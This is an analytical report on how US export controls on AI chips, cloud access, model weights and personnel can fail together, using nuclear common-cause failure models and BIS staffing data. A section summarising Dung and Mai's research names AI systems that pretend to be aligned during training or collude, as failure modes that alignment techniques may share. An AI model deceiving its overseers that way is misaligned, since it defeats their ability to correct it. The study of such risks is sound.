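# Shared causes of failure in chip, cloud, model-weight and personnel controls on AI

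## The four controls and what counts as a failure

Governments and companies that want to limit who can get advanced AI restrict four things: the chips that train and run it, rented access to those chips, the finished models, and the people who know how to build them. Chip controls are export licences, bans and checks on advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. Cloud controls are rules and checks on who may rent remote access to advanced chips. Weight controls are security measures and legal limits that stop outsiders from copying or exporting a trained model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Personnel controls limit who may learn AI know-how or take it elsewhere. They include vetting, visas, trade-secret law and the licences an employer may need before a foreign employee sees controlled technology.

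Four controls give more protection than one only if they do not all fail for the same reason. A trade deal, a budget cut or one employee in the wrong job might undo several at once, and a determined buyer would then face fewer than four obstacles.

Suppose a Chinese AI company is barred from buying the most advanced American chips but wants a frontier model, meaning one about as capable as the best in the world. The company can train its own, which takes a very large number of advanced chips, or obtain a model that somebody else has trained. The four controls apply at different points on these two routes.

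### What each control protects, and who would notice a breach

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes the chip rules, grants the licences and investigates violations, while the Justice Department prosecutes the criminal cases. Others do much of the daily work. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which governs sales of Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to China, the exporter must certify that the chips fall below set performance limits, that the sale will not delay any American customer's order, and that shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. The buyer must screen the people who use the chips remotely, and an independent American laboratory must test a sample before export. BIS and other agencies then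 decide case by case. BIS has committed to confirming the certifications routinely, but it starts from information supplied by the exporter, the buyer and the laboratory.

After chips are exported, tips, company records and end-use checks can reveal diversion, the movement of a controlled product to a buyer or country not allowed to have it. End-use checks are inspections of whether exported goods are where the buyer said they would be and are being used as declared. No American law yet requires exporters to verify a chip's location after delivery. The Chip Security Act would require this, through facility inspections, company statements or signals from the chip itself. It is one of three such bills that may go into the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In *Basic Problems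 With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, points to two weaknesses in the version that a House committee passed in March. It gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement, and it allows inspections that are merely "periodic", so a guilty party could move its chips before the auditors arrive.

The chip control fails when the barred developer gets enough advanced chips of its own, at home or through a front company abroad, to matter for training or running a frontier model. A full data hall is enough, unlike a few chips in a suitcase.

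Cloud controls apply when a developer uses chips that somebody else owns, and until recently they restricted little. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley, traces the gap to a 2009 opinion, reaffirmed in 2014 by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), that providing computing capacity over a network fell outside its regulations. Industry relied on that reading, under which a developer barred from buying chips could lawfully rent them in a third country. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 narrows the gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they have "knowledge" that a data centre will use the chips to supply significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China. BIS issued the rule, but its own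 *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council.

A rule that depends on knowledge puts the burden on whoever is in a position to know. The data-centre operator sees the accounts, payments and volume of use, but it may still be honestly mistaken about who is behind a customer with a Singapore address. If so, the exporter and BIS are likely to be mistaken too. The cloud control fails when the barred developer gets sustained use of enough advanced chips owned by someone else, whether the rental was concealed, tolerated or legal.

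Weights are harder to watch than chips because a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place. The United States currently has no standing export control on weights, but some states have passed laws on securing them. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires developers to publish, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against transfer by insiders or outsiders (Mayer Brown, 2025). The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). Illinois goes further with a law, effective from January 2027, that requires safeguards against theft and tampering, according to Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*.

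In practice the AI company chooses the safeguards, runs them and is the first to know if they have failed, and it may be the only one that ever finds out. California requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to its Office of Emergency Services, but Goodwin (2025) quotes a definition that covers the theft of weights only where it "results in death, bodily injury". A quiet theft by the barred developer would fall outside that wording until someone was harmed. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, want Washington to treat laboratory security as a national responsibility rather than "a private business decision", which is a fair description of how most of it works now. There is a federal framework for releasing advanced models, but in October Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted that the administration had not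 made it public, so outsiders can't be sure which models it covers.

The weight control fails when a usable copy of weights that their owner meant to keep secret reaches the barred developer. Asking a model questions over the internet does not count, because the barred developer does not receive the weights. Downloading published weights does not count either, because they are no longer secret. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) observes that developers lose control of weights when they publish them.

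Personnel controls cover what people know and can access. Cremean (2026) notes that export law can restrict the transfer of AI-related information to foreign people as well as to foreign countries. When a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, the law treats the release as a "deemed export" to that person's country. Greenberg Traurig warns that a deemed export can occur when a foreign employee or contractor uses a controlled model even indirectly, such as through an internal tool that forwards requests to it.

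On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Fortune (2026) reported that the order also covered foreign nationals in the United States, including Anthropic's non-citizen staff. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented, partly because earlier controls had applied to a model's weights but never to the model itself.

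Orders like that are rare. Usually the employer decides whom to hire and what each person may open, and consular officers decide on visas. The employer's security staff are the people most likely to spot an engineer copying files before resigning. The personnel control fails when someone, whether a spy, a recruit or a careless contractor, gives the barred developer know-how or access that the control was meant to withhold. This definition is the vaguest of the four because engineers change jobs all the time, and the line between general skill and protected knowledge is hard to draw even in court.

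### One behind another, or side by side

If the barred developer steals a frontier model's weights, it still has to buy, smuggle or rent chips to run them, so the chip and cloud controls serve as a backup to the weight control. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had this arrangement in mind in January 2025, when it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the next administration abandoned. According to the passage that King & Spalding quote, the rule aimed to keep the most advanced American weights under strict security when they were stored abroad, and to confine the large chip clusters needed for training to places with a low risk of diversion. The rule's text also linked the cloud and weight controls. A cloud provider helping certain foreign customers to train a model of the controlled class was supposed to ask whether the customer meant to export the model.

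Chip and cloud controls, by contrast, must both hold, because the developer can get computing power if either one fails. It does not much care who owns the servers. If smuggling chips becomes too risky, it can rent computing power, and if cloud providers start asking questions, it can go back to smuggling.

The route through stolen weights opens only if the weight control fails and either the chip or the cloud control also fails. The route through training opens if either the chip or the cloud control fails on a large enough scale and the developer has the know-how, some of which it may have to get by poaching staff. Running a finished model takes far less hardware than training one, so a leak of chips too small for training a frontier model might be enough to run a stolen one. An insider can help on both routes, by handing over the weights or by explaining how to train with less hardware.

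### Breached, unapplied or relaxed

The most obvious kind of failure is a breach, in which someone defeats a control that others are trying to enforce. For example, a smuggler ships servers under false papers, or a hacker copies a model's weights.

A control can also exist on paper without being enforced. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created an export classification, 4E091, in the Diffusion Rule to cover the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, but the classification stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. BIS formally removed it in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster.

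Finally, the government that made a control can deliberately relax it. Under the January 2026 chip rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews licence applications for the H200 class of chips case by case instead of presuming it will refuse them. Two months earlier, BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) had suspended a rule extending restrictions to the affiliates of companies on its lists. At the end of June 2026, the Commerce Department lifted its order against Anthropic after less than three weeks. In return, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026), the company agreed to take steps against misuse and trained a filter that blocks the reported way round its safeguards more than 99% of the time.

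Failure here refers to the state of the barrier, not the merits of the policy, so a deliberate decision can count as one. BIS defended the January rule as good for American leadership in AI, and it may be right. But a barred developer can use a chip equally well whether it arrived under a licence or under a false label. Counting only breaches would also leave out the choices of the officials in charge, who can often change more than one control.

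A developer can also receive less than the law permits. Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, reported in November that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in a single quarter and then stopped shipping them, although the approval still stood. While the halt lasts, fewer chips reach China than the relaxed control allows, because of a company's decision rather than the government's.

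The three kinds of failure are not equally well documented. BIS publishes its relaxations in the Federal Register. Non-enforcement is sometimes announced, as in May 2025, and sometimes not. People who breach a control try to leave no record. Any list of known failures therefore probably overrepresents relaxations and underrepresents breaches, and estimates based on such a list have the same bias.

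### Independent failure and shared causes

Two controls fail independently when the failure of one does not change the probability that the other fails. For example, if a hacker copies a laboratory's weights through a software flaw, that gives no reason to expect chip smuggling to become easier. But if a government shutdown sends home both the officials who inspect exported chips and those who investigate data centres, a halt in chip inspections is a reason to expect less scrutiny of rented computing too. The shutdown is a shared cause, meaning a single event or condition that makes two or more controls fail or weaken. Engineers call this a common cause. A shared cause can also develop slowly or persist for years, as a chronic shortage of inspectors might.

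Controls run by different departments do not necessarily fail independently. Both may depend on the same tip-off, or the same bribe may defeat both. Two controls run by one office may also fail for unrelated reasons. In some cases, the failure of one control can make a breach of another less likely. For example, a developer that has smuggled all the chips it needs has no reason to rent computing power through the cloud. The relationship may differ across the six possible pairs of controls.

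As of early December 2026, the work on the American side divides as follows.

| Control | Rule-maker | Day-to-day operator | Source of information about a breach | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | BIS | BIS licensing staff; exporters; buyers; testing laboratories | Exporters' and buyers' records; laboratory tests; BIS end-use checks; tips | BIS; Justice Department |
| Cloud | BIS, with the Treasury and the National Security Council | Data-centre operators; exporters | Operators' customer records; exporters' enquiries; tips | BIS; Justice Department |
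| Weight | State legislatures; Commerce Department, by orders to single companies; AI companies' own policies | AI companies | AI companies' security staff; incident reports to state offices | State attorneys general; BIS, where an order applies; Justice Department, for theft |
| Personnel | BIS, for deemed exports; Congress, for visas and trade secrets; AI companies' own policies | AI companies, as employers; consular officers | AI companies' security staff; federal investigators | BIS; Justice Department; immigration authorities |

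## How to test for a shared cause and estimate its effect

Nuclear engineers have studied shared causes of failure for decades because reactors depend on backups. A second cooling pump is little use if the same cause stops both pumps. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has issued guidance on the problem since the 1980s. The method has four basic steps, which an analyst can also apply to controls on AI.

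1. List the controls and what each one needs in order to work: staff, money, information, legal authority, equipment.
2. Name a root cause, meaning the specific event or condition that would start the trouble. A flood or a hiring freeze will do, but "political risk" is too vague to trace.
3. Find the coupling factor, which is whatever the controls have in common that lets the root cause reach each of them, such as the same staff, supplier or law.
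4. Look for a defence that breaks the coupling, such as a second supplier or a separate budget.

If the root cause reaches two controls and no defence stands in its way, the two have a shared cause.

### From root cause to coupling factor

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan off from the electricity grid, and the emergency diesel generators started. Less than an hour later, a tsunami flooded the site. It was more than twice as high as the plant was designed to withstand. Only one emergency generator, at Unit 6, was still supplying power, and several reactors had also lost their backup batteries. Three reactor cores melted over the following days.

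The controls here were the plant's sources of emergency power, the root cause was the tsunami, and the coupling factor was the low position of the equipment. Some of the generators had a different cooling system from the rest and stood where the water did not ruin them. Two of these still stopped supplying power because the water had reached their switchgear in a basement. An engineer who compared only the generators would have seen that they differed, but would have had to trace the cables to find the weakness. At Unit 6, the surviving generator and its switchgear both stayed dry, and a defence against this coupling has to protect both.

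The NRC's *Common Cause Component Modeling and Treatment of Cross-Unit Common-Cause Failures* says that similar components in different systems, or in neighbouring reactors, can share hardware, design, maintenance practices, operating practices and surroundings. These are things to look for, and each has a rough counterpart among the controls on AI.

| What reactor components may share | Counterpart among controls on AI |
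|---|---|
| Hardware or manufacturer | One company's chips, servers or software |
| Design | One legal definition or technical threshold in several rules |
| Maintenance | The same inspectors or auditors |
| Operating practice | The same list of barred customers, or the same screening routine |
| Surroundings | The same budget, government or trade dispute |

Two controls can differ and still share a cause of failure. Reactors often have both motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps, so that a loss of electricity will not stop them all. The NRC document describes a 1998 case in which pumps of both kinds failed at one plant because of their packing, the material that seals the shaft, which was the same in both. Programs written separately to one specification also failed together in an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), researchers have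 since repeated that experiment with AI-written code.

A government shutdown stops both chip inspections and data-centre investigations. The root cause is a lapse in funding, and the coupling factor is the budget that pays both groups of officials. AI companies pay their own security staff, so the lapse does not affect the model-weight control through that budget. Applicants' fees largely fund visa work, which protects part of the personnel control. A shutdown is therefore a shared cause for the chip and cloud controls, and much less of one for the other five pairs. A different root cause, such as a trade deal, could change the answer for every pair, so the analyst has to repeat the test for each root cause.

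Running the test many times can lead to counting the same problem twice. The NRC document describes risk models that placed the same diesel generator in several overlapping groups and so overstated the chance of a joint failure. Someone who lists "government shutdown", "too few inspectors" and "budget cuts" as separate threats to the chip and cloud controls could make the same mistake.

### Cascades, coincidences and patient attackers

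Two controls can fail in the same year without a shared cause, as in a cascade, where the failure of one control causes another to fail. For example, a foreign intelligence service might recruit an engineer at an AI company, who then copies the model weights. The failure of the personnel control has caused the weight control to fail. If the company had instead laid off its vetting staff and its security engineers in the same week, the layoffs would be a shared cause, because they would have weakened both controls directly.

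One way to distinguish a shared cause from a chain of failures is to ask whether repairing the first control in time would have saved the second. Catching the recruited engineer early would have kept the weights safe, so the first failure led to the second. Rehiring the vetting staff would not have replaced the missing security engineers, which suggests a shared cause. Fukushima involved both, since the water hit batteries and switchgear directly, and the loss of the switchgear then left two working generators unusable.

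The probability of a cascade is the probability that one control fails multiplied by the probability that its failure causes another to fail. If the personnel control fails with probability 0.1 in a year, and half of those failures lead to stolen weights, cascades produce a joint failure with probability 0.05. Two independent controls that each fail with probability 0.1 would fail together with probability 0.01. A cascade may also run in only one direction. For example, an outside hacker who steals the weights does not undo the vetting of staff. It is therefore better to model a cascade as its own path. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*, recommend this for digital control systems in reactors when one digital failure disables several components that depend on it. They want engineers to model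 that dependency explicitly instead of including it in a general common-cause estimate.

Independent controls fail in the same year more often than people tend to expect. If four independent controls each have a 10% chance of failing in any year, the chance that at least two fail in a given year is about 5%, and the chance that this happens at least once in ten years is about 42%. A single year with two or more failures is thus weak evidence of a shared cause. An analyst who claims one should be able to name the coupling factor.

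An attacker who can wait can find two controls weak at the same time even if they share no cause of failure. Suppose each control is weak in one month out of ten, for unrelated reasons. Both are weak in about one month out of a hundred, so an attack at a random moment would rarely find them both weak. But an attacker who can see the state of both controls and is willing to wait ten years has about a 70% chance of finding at least one such month. Since there is no shared cause to remove, the remedy is to repair weaknesses faster or hide them better.

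For AI, the two failures may not have to coincide. A barred developer that steals a model's weights can keep them until it finds the chips to run them. The weights lose value as newer models come out, which limits how long the developer can usefully wait, but the weight control and the chip control can fail many months apart and still leave it with a working model. An analysis that looks only for simultaneous failures would miss this case.

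### Controls that back each other up

Suppose an opponent must defeat four controls, each of which fails with probability 0.1 in a given year. These numbers, and any later ones given without a source, are illustrative. Nobody has measured the real ones. If the controls fail independently, the chance that all four fail is 0.1⁴, or one in ten thousand.

The beta-factor model is the simplest way to add a shared cause. The beta factor, written β, is the fraction of a control's failures that come from a cause hitting all the controls at once. If Q is the chance that one control fails and n is the number of controls, then

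probability that all fail = βQ + (1 − βQ) × ((1 − β)Q)ⁿ

The first term is the chance that the shared cause strikes. The rest is the chance that it does not strike and all the controls fail separately anyway. With Q at 0.1 and β at 0.1, the shared cause strikes with probability 0.01, and each control has a separate failure probability of 0.09. The sum is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.09⁴, or about 0.0101. That is roughly a hundred times worse than independence, although nine-tenths of each control's failures still have nothing to do with the others. (The formula is a slight approximation: it puts a single control's total chance of failure at 0.0991.)

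Almost all of the 0.0101 comes from the shared cause. Adding a fifth control of the same kind lowers the total only from 0.01006 to 0.01001, because the shared cause also disables the fifth control. If the fifth control instead fails three times in ten but is unaffected by the shared cause, the total drops to about 0.003. A mediocre control can therefore reduce the risk far more than a good one that shares the other controls' weaknesses. The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that extra guards can even make a site less secure.

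In this example, even a beta factor of 0.001 doubles the chance that all four controls fail, and a beta factor of 0.01 makes it eleven times as high.

Reactor data give some idea of real beta factors, at least for machines. Engineers now mostly use a more detailed version called the alpha-factor model. They count the failure events that disabled exactly one component in a group, exactly two, and so on, then divide each count by the total number of events. For motor-driven pumps that fail to start, Ma and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 1.1% of failure events disable two pumps. That corresponds to a beta factor of about 0.01 or 0.02, depending on how the plant tests its pumps. The 0.1 used above is several times higher, but it may still be too low for controls that depend on one government.

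The beta-factor model also assumes that a shared cause always defeats every component in a group, which is often wrong. Ma and colleagues (2026) count 405 common-cause events in American reactors from 1997 to 2020, of which only 69 were complete failures of the group. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) describes a partial failure in 1961, when a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs. One bomb began its detonation sequence. The fall disengaged one of its four safety mechanisms and the break-up of the aircraft defeated two more, but the fourth, a low-voltage switch, prevented the explosion.

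A bad-state model captures causes of that sort. It supposes that the world is sometimes in a condition that makes every control weaker without making any of them certain to fail. Political neglect of enforcement might be such a condition. Let the bad state occur with probability 0.1, and let each control fail with probability 0.7 while it lasts. To keep each control's overall rate at 0.1, the failure rate in normal times must be one in thirty, because 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 1/30 = 0.1. The chance that all four fail is then

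0.1 × 0.7⁴ + 0.9 × (1/30)⁴ ≈ 0.024

This is about 240 times the figure for independent controls. Examining the controls one at a time would not reveal the difference, since each still fails one year in ten.

| Controls that must all fail | Independent | Beta factor of 0.1 | Bad state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.099 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.018 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0107 | 0.034 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.0101 | 0.024 |
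| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.0100 | 0.017 |

The two models differ on how much extra controls help. Under the beta-factor model, controls after the third barely reduce the risk. Under the other model, each further control still has a 30% chance of holding in a bad state, so a fifth lowers the risk by about 30%, but it takes seven controls to bring the risk below 0.01.

In the bad-state model, the failure of one control makes it more likely that the others are failing too. When a control fails, the chance that the world is in the bad state rises from 0.1 to 0.7, because 70% of failures happen in that state. The chance that each other control is also failing rises from 0.1 to 0.5. On these numbers, an official who learns of a serious breach of the chip control should check the cloud control the same week.

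Making each control less likely to fail during a bad state can reduce risk more than making bad states rarer. Halving the frequency of the bad state halves the risk, to 0.012. Cutting each control's failure rate during the bad state from 0.7 to 0.5 lowers the risk to about 0.006, because the four controls' failure rates are multiplied together.

Analysts can also estimate a beta factor by treating each coupling factor separately. *Feasibility Study of Developing Alternative Common-Cause Failure Model for Event Assessment* (Ma, Knudsen and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that multiplies the share of failures that could spread through each coupling factor by the fraction of those that do, then adds the results. Suppose that 40% of chip-control failures have causes that could reach the cloud control through shared enforcement staff, and a fifth of those do. Suppose that another 30% could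 reach it through political decisions, and half of those do. The beta factor for the pair is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.23. If a law stopped political decisions from affecting both controls, the beta factor would fall to 0.08. With each control failing at a rate of 0.1, the chance that both fail would drop from about 0.029 to 0.016, if the law had no other effect. All of these inputs would be guesses, but listing them separately lets readers see which ones they dispute.

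### Alternative routes

Dependence between controls instead lowers the chance of a breach when one failure is enough. If an opponent can choose among four routes, each closed by its own control with a 0.1 probability of failure, the chance that at least one route is open is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.344, when the controls fail independently. If the controls always fail together, the chance is only 0.1.

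This happens because an average of 0.4 controls fail per year in both cases, but dependence concentrates those failures in the same few years and leaves the other years with none. An opponent who needs only one opening is no better off with four at once than with one.

The controls on AI combine the two arrangements. The second row of the table below shows the stolen-weights route, and the third shows the training route for a developer that already has the know-how. In every row, each control fails with probability 0.1.

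| What must fail | Independent | Beta factor of 0.1 | Bad state | Complete dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four controls | 0.0001 | 0.010 | 0.024 | 0.1 |
| Weight control, and chip or cloud control | 0.019 | 0.025 | 0.066 | 0.1 |
| Chip or cloud control | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.1 |
| Any one of the four | 0.344 | 0.321 | 0.213 | 0.1 |

Shared causes do the most harm where controls are meant to back each other up. Compared with independence, complete dependence makes the stolen-weights route about five times more likely to open and roughly halves the chance that the training route opens. A shared cause that affects only the chip and cloud controls therefore makes it somewhat less likely that any computing power leaks. A shared cause that affects the weight control and either of the other two is more dangerous, because it disables the weight control and its backup together.

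The table simplifies by using the same failure rate for chip controls on both routes. A leak big enough to run a stolen model is surely more likely than one big enough for a training run, so the real figures for the stolen-weights route should be higher relative to those for the training route.

These numbers are also not a good reason to welcome dependence between the chip and cloud controls, because they measure only the chance that a route opens, not how much computing power gets through. A developer may obtain far more computing power in a year when both controls fail than in a year when only one does.

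### The same question about AI alignment techniques

AI researchers have started to ask about shared failures in the neighbouring field of alignment, which develops techniques for making AI systems behave as people intend. Several AI companies describe their safety work as a stack of such techniques. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) starts from the same arithmetic as above. If ten techniques each fail with probability 0.1, and fail independently, all ten will fail together once in ten billion cases. If their failures are perfectly correlated, the probability that all ten fail together is 0.1, and nine of the techniques add no protection.

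They then compare seven techniques against seven failure modes, which are conditions under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. For example, AI systems might learn early in training to pretend to be aligned, or judging a piece of work might be about as hard as doing it. They reason from the published research about whether each technique would be vulnerable to each condition.

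Three inexpensive techniques have very similar vulnerabilities. In the first, people rate a model's answers and the training rewards the answers they prefer. In the second, an AI system rates the answers, guided by written principles. In the third, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. Dung and Mai find the second and third vulnerable to the same six of the seven conditions, and the first to five of those six. They attribute the overlap to the standard training process that all three rely on, which engineers would call the coupling factor.

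Other combinations look better. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering reads and adjusts patterns of activity inside a model. Debate can expose a system that only pretends to be aligned, which could fool representation engineering, while representation engineering withstands several conditions that would defeat debate. Dung and Mai conclude that the pair "prevents almost all failure modes". But in their table, both are still vulnerable to one condition, in which a model behaves well in training but generalizes dangerously to new situations. Six of the seven techniques have that weakness.

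The analysis is a first attempt that its authors call exploratory. It gives no probability for any of the conditions, so sharing four unlikely weaknesses might matter less than sharing one likely weakness. The table and the text conflict on one technique, iterated amplification, in which a person breaks hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AI systems. It is prone to both deception and collusion according to the text, but to neither according to the table. It therefore has either four weaknesses or two, which affects the authors' claim that it is among the most promising techniques.

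Their practical advice agrees with the calculation for the poor but separate fifth control. They argue that research money should often go to a technique whose failures are unlike those of the others, even if it fails more often. Their method is also useful for export controls because it doesn't need a record of past failures. An analyst can use what is known about how each control works to draw up a grid of controls against conditions.

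### What carries over from reactors to export controls

The search for root causes and coupling factors carries over well to AI controls, because it depends on knowing who does what and with which resources, and much of that is public. The direction of the calculated effect also carries over, because it depends on how the controls are arranged, not on anything specific to pumps.

Ma and colleagues (2026) report that starting estimates for joint failure in reactors are two to three times higher than average when the cause lies in the surroundings, such as fire, debris or extreme temperature, and about half the average when a part fails from within. Conditions that surround several policy controls, such as a budget or a diplomatic relationship, may likewise deserve more attention than flaws inside any one control. This is only an analogy, but it seems sensible to examine those conditions first.

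Nuclear industry estimates of joint failures transfer poorly to AI controls. Even the nuclear industry, where dozens of reactors have reported faults for decades, is running short of data. Joint failures fell from about 33 a year in 1997–2001 to about three a year in 2017–2020, and Ma and colleagues (2026) warn that this decline will make estimates harder to produce. For AI, the first broad American chip controls date only from October 2022, nobody keeps a common record of failures across the four kinds of control, and the known failures are a skewed sample.

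The number of people who have tried to smuggle chips or copy weights is also unknown, so ten known cases could mean that a control stops nearly everyone or nearly no one. By contrast, a reactor operator knows how many times a pump was called on to start, and can calculate its failures per attempt.

The standard models also assume that the components in a group are equally reliable. That is reasonable for two diesel generators of the same make but hard to defend for a licensing office and a company's security team. A safer approach is to analyze one pair of controls at a time, give each control its own failure rate, and try a range of values for the coupling between them. If the conclusion changes within that range, the analyst should report that rather than pick a middle value.

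The largest difference is that these controls face an opponent. Unlike a tsunami, a barred developer or an intelligence service can study the controls, find out what they have in common and attack that. A coupling factor that would cause trouble by accident once in fifty years may cause it next year if somebody is looking for it, so past failure rates can be badly misleading even where they exist. An opponent can also make joint failures rarer than they would be by chance, because someone who succeeds in smuggling chips may never need to test the cloud control, which may then look stronger than it is.

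An analyst can still estimate a minimum for the risk without a database. If there is a 2% chance in a given year of a single event that would defeat all four controls, the chance that all four fail that year is at least 2%, however good each control is on its own. Estimating the probability of that event is hard, but it takes far less work than estimating four failure rates and how the failures depend on one another.

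## One enforcement agency behind several controls

BIS is the most obvious candidate for a shared cause because it has some role in each of the four controls. In 2024 it had funding for 585 positions, plainly a small staff for work that ranges from advanced chips to firearms and tariff investigations. It is harder to establish whether its troubles have weakened several controls at the same time.

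### The same people on different controls

For the chip control, BIS needs inspectors abroad as well as licensing officers at home. In fiscal year 2025, it completed 1,840 end-use checks on goods of every kind in 73 countries, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. All but 54 took place after shipment. Officers stationed at American embassies and consulates did about 88% of all the checks. BIS had only twelve such officers, in ten cities, according to its *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request*. If that number held all year, each officer did an average of about 135 checks.

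The chip and cloud controls began to merge in January 2026 under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule on H200-class chips, which requires applicants to name any remote users who are in China or seven other places, or whose parent companies are based there. The same reviewer therefore judges both where the chips will go and who may use them remotely, so one careless review can weaken both controls. Since November 2026, BIS has also had to handle licences under the new remote-access rule, and its overseas officers are the natural people to visit the data centres involved.

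For the personnel control, BIS decides on deemed-export licences, and its agents investigate unlicensed transfers of technology. These can happen through "oral or visual release", which may mean a conversation or a glance at a screen, with no shipment to inspect afterwards.

BIS does the least work on the control of model weights, now that the AI Diffusion Rule's licence requirement for them is gone. But an order to a single company, like the one to Anthropic in June 2026, can create licensing work at short notice, and that work would presumably fall to the same office.

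The closest link between units inside BIS may be a group of 33 engineers and other technical staff. They work in Export Administration, which handles licences, but about 150 criminal investigators in the separate enforcement unit rely on them. Before an agent can get a warrant or a prosecutor can file charges, a specialist has to establish what an item is and whether it needed a licence, and may later have to testify. Staff departures from the licensing unit can therefore slow criminal cases too.

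The investigators also have heavy caseloads. In its 2026 request, BIS put the average at 23 cases per field agent, compared with 6 to 10 for FBI and Homeland Security agents who work on similar matters. (Elsewhere the same document gives 26 cases and another 19 leads.) If one agent can properly handle at most ten cases, more than half of the 23 get too little attention, whether they concern smuggled chips, a hidden data-centre customer or a foreign employee. Because the same agents enforce several controls, a large chip-smuggling case can also leave them less time for everything else.

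The Entity List, BIS's trade blacklist, is another coupling factor. Chip exporters check their customers against it, and under the January rule buyers must also keep barred parties from using the chips remotely. A front company that BIS has not listed can pass both checks.

### Staff and money

BIS grew for a decade before its recent losses. *Export Controls* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, shows that BIS's funded posts rose from 403 in fiscal 2013 to 585 in fiscal 2024, while its funding roughly doubled. Most of the new money came in 2022 and 2023. BIS used it mainly to enforce controls on Russia and to set up an office for the security of communications technology, so work on AI chips had to compete with both for resources.

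| Fiscal year | Requested | Enacted | Funded or requested posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | | $191 million | 585 funded |
| 2025 | | $191 million | |
| 2026 | $303 million | $235 million | 830 requested |
| 2027 | $450 million | Still a request in July 2026 | 1,077 requested |

Congress has supported BIS but given it less money than the administration requested. The House Appropriations Committee backed the full $303 million for 2026, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025), but the final figure was $235 million (Torres, 2026). In April 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told House appropriators that new agents would pay for themselves in fines, a day after the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced several export-control bills (Roll Call, *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS*, 2026). A 2025 law also requires BIS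 to report to Congress every year on end-use checks and licence applications that involve listed companies (Akin Gump, *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress*, 2025).

The 1,077 posts in the 2027 request are BIS's total staff, although Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027* presents them as additional. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* lists only 385 new posts: 290 agents, 57 people to generate leads and prosecute cases, and 38 engineers. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who runs BIS, gave a similar breakdown to the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 July. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) says the enforcement unit would grow from 299 posts to 669 and the licensing unit would gain 38. Together with the 338 posts that the rest of BIS had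 in 2024, that makes 1,045, close to the 1,077 requested.

The claim that "20%" of the staff has left also needs clarifying, because two different figures happen to be nearly the same. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote in a letter of 29 July 2026 that the Commerce Department had lost roughly 20% of its staff (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). Her source, GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2026), reports 9,521 departures from the whole department in 2025, or 21% of its average workforce, and gives no figure for BIS. Because the department also hired people, its headcount fell by less, from 48,804 to 42,084, or about 14%.

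A Bloomberg report of April 2026, reprinted by Transport Topics as *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, cites federal personnel data showing that BIS had 101 fewer employees than in 2024, a fall of 19%. That report, rather than Warren's letter, is the evidence that BIS lost about a fifth of its staff. The loss was steeper than the decline of just over 11% that GAO found across 22 large federal agencies between December 2024 and January 2026.

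The number of funded posts can rise while the number of staff falls. The enforcement unit went from 247 funded posts in 2024 to 299 in 2026, while the agency as a whole shrank. Most of the extra money for 2026 went to enforcement jobs, while the licensing unit lost nearly a fifth of its staff, including at least 15 licensing officers and the director responsible for semiconductor licences.

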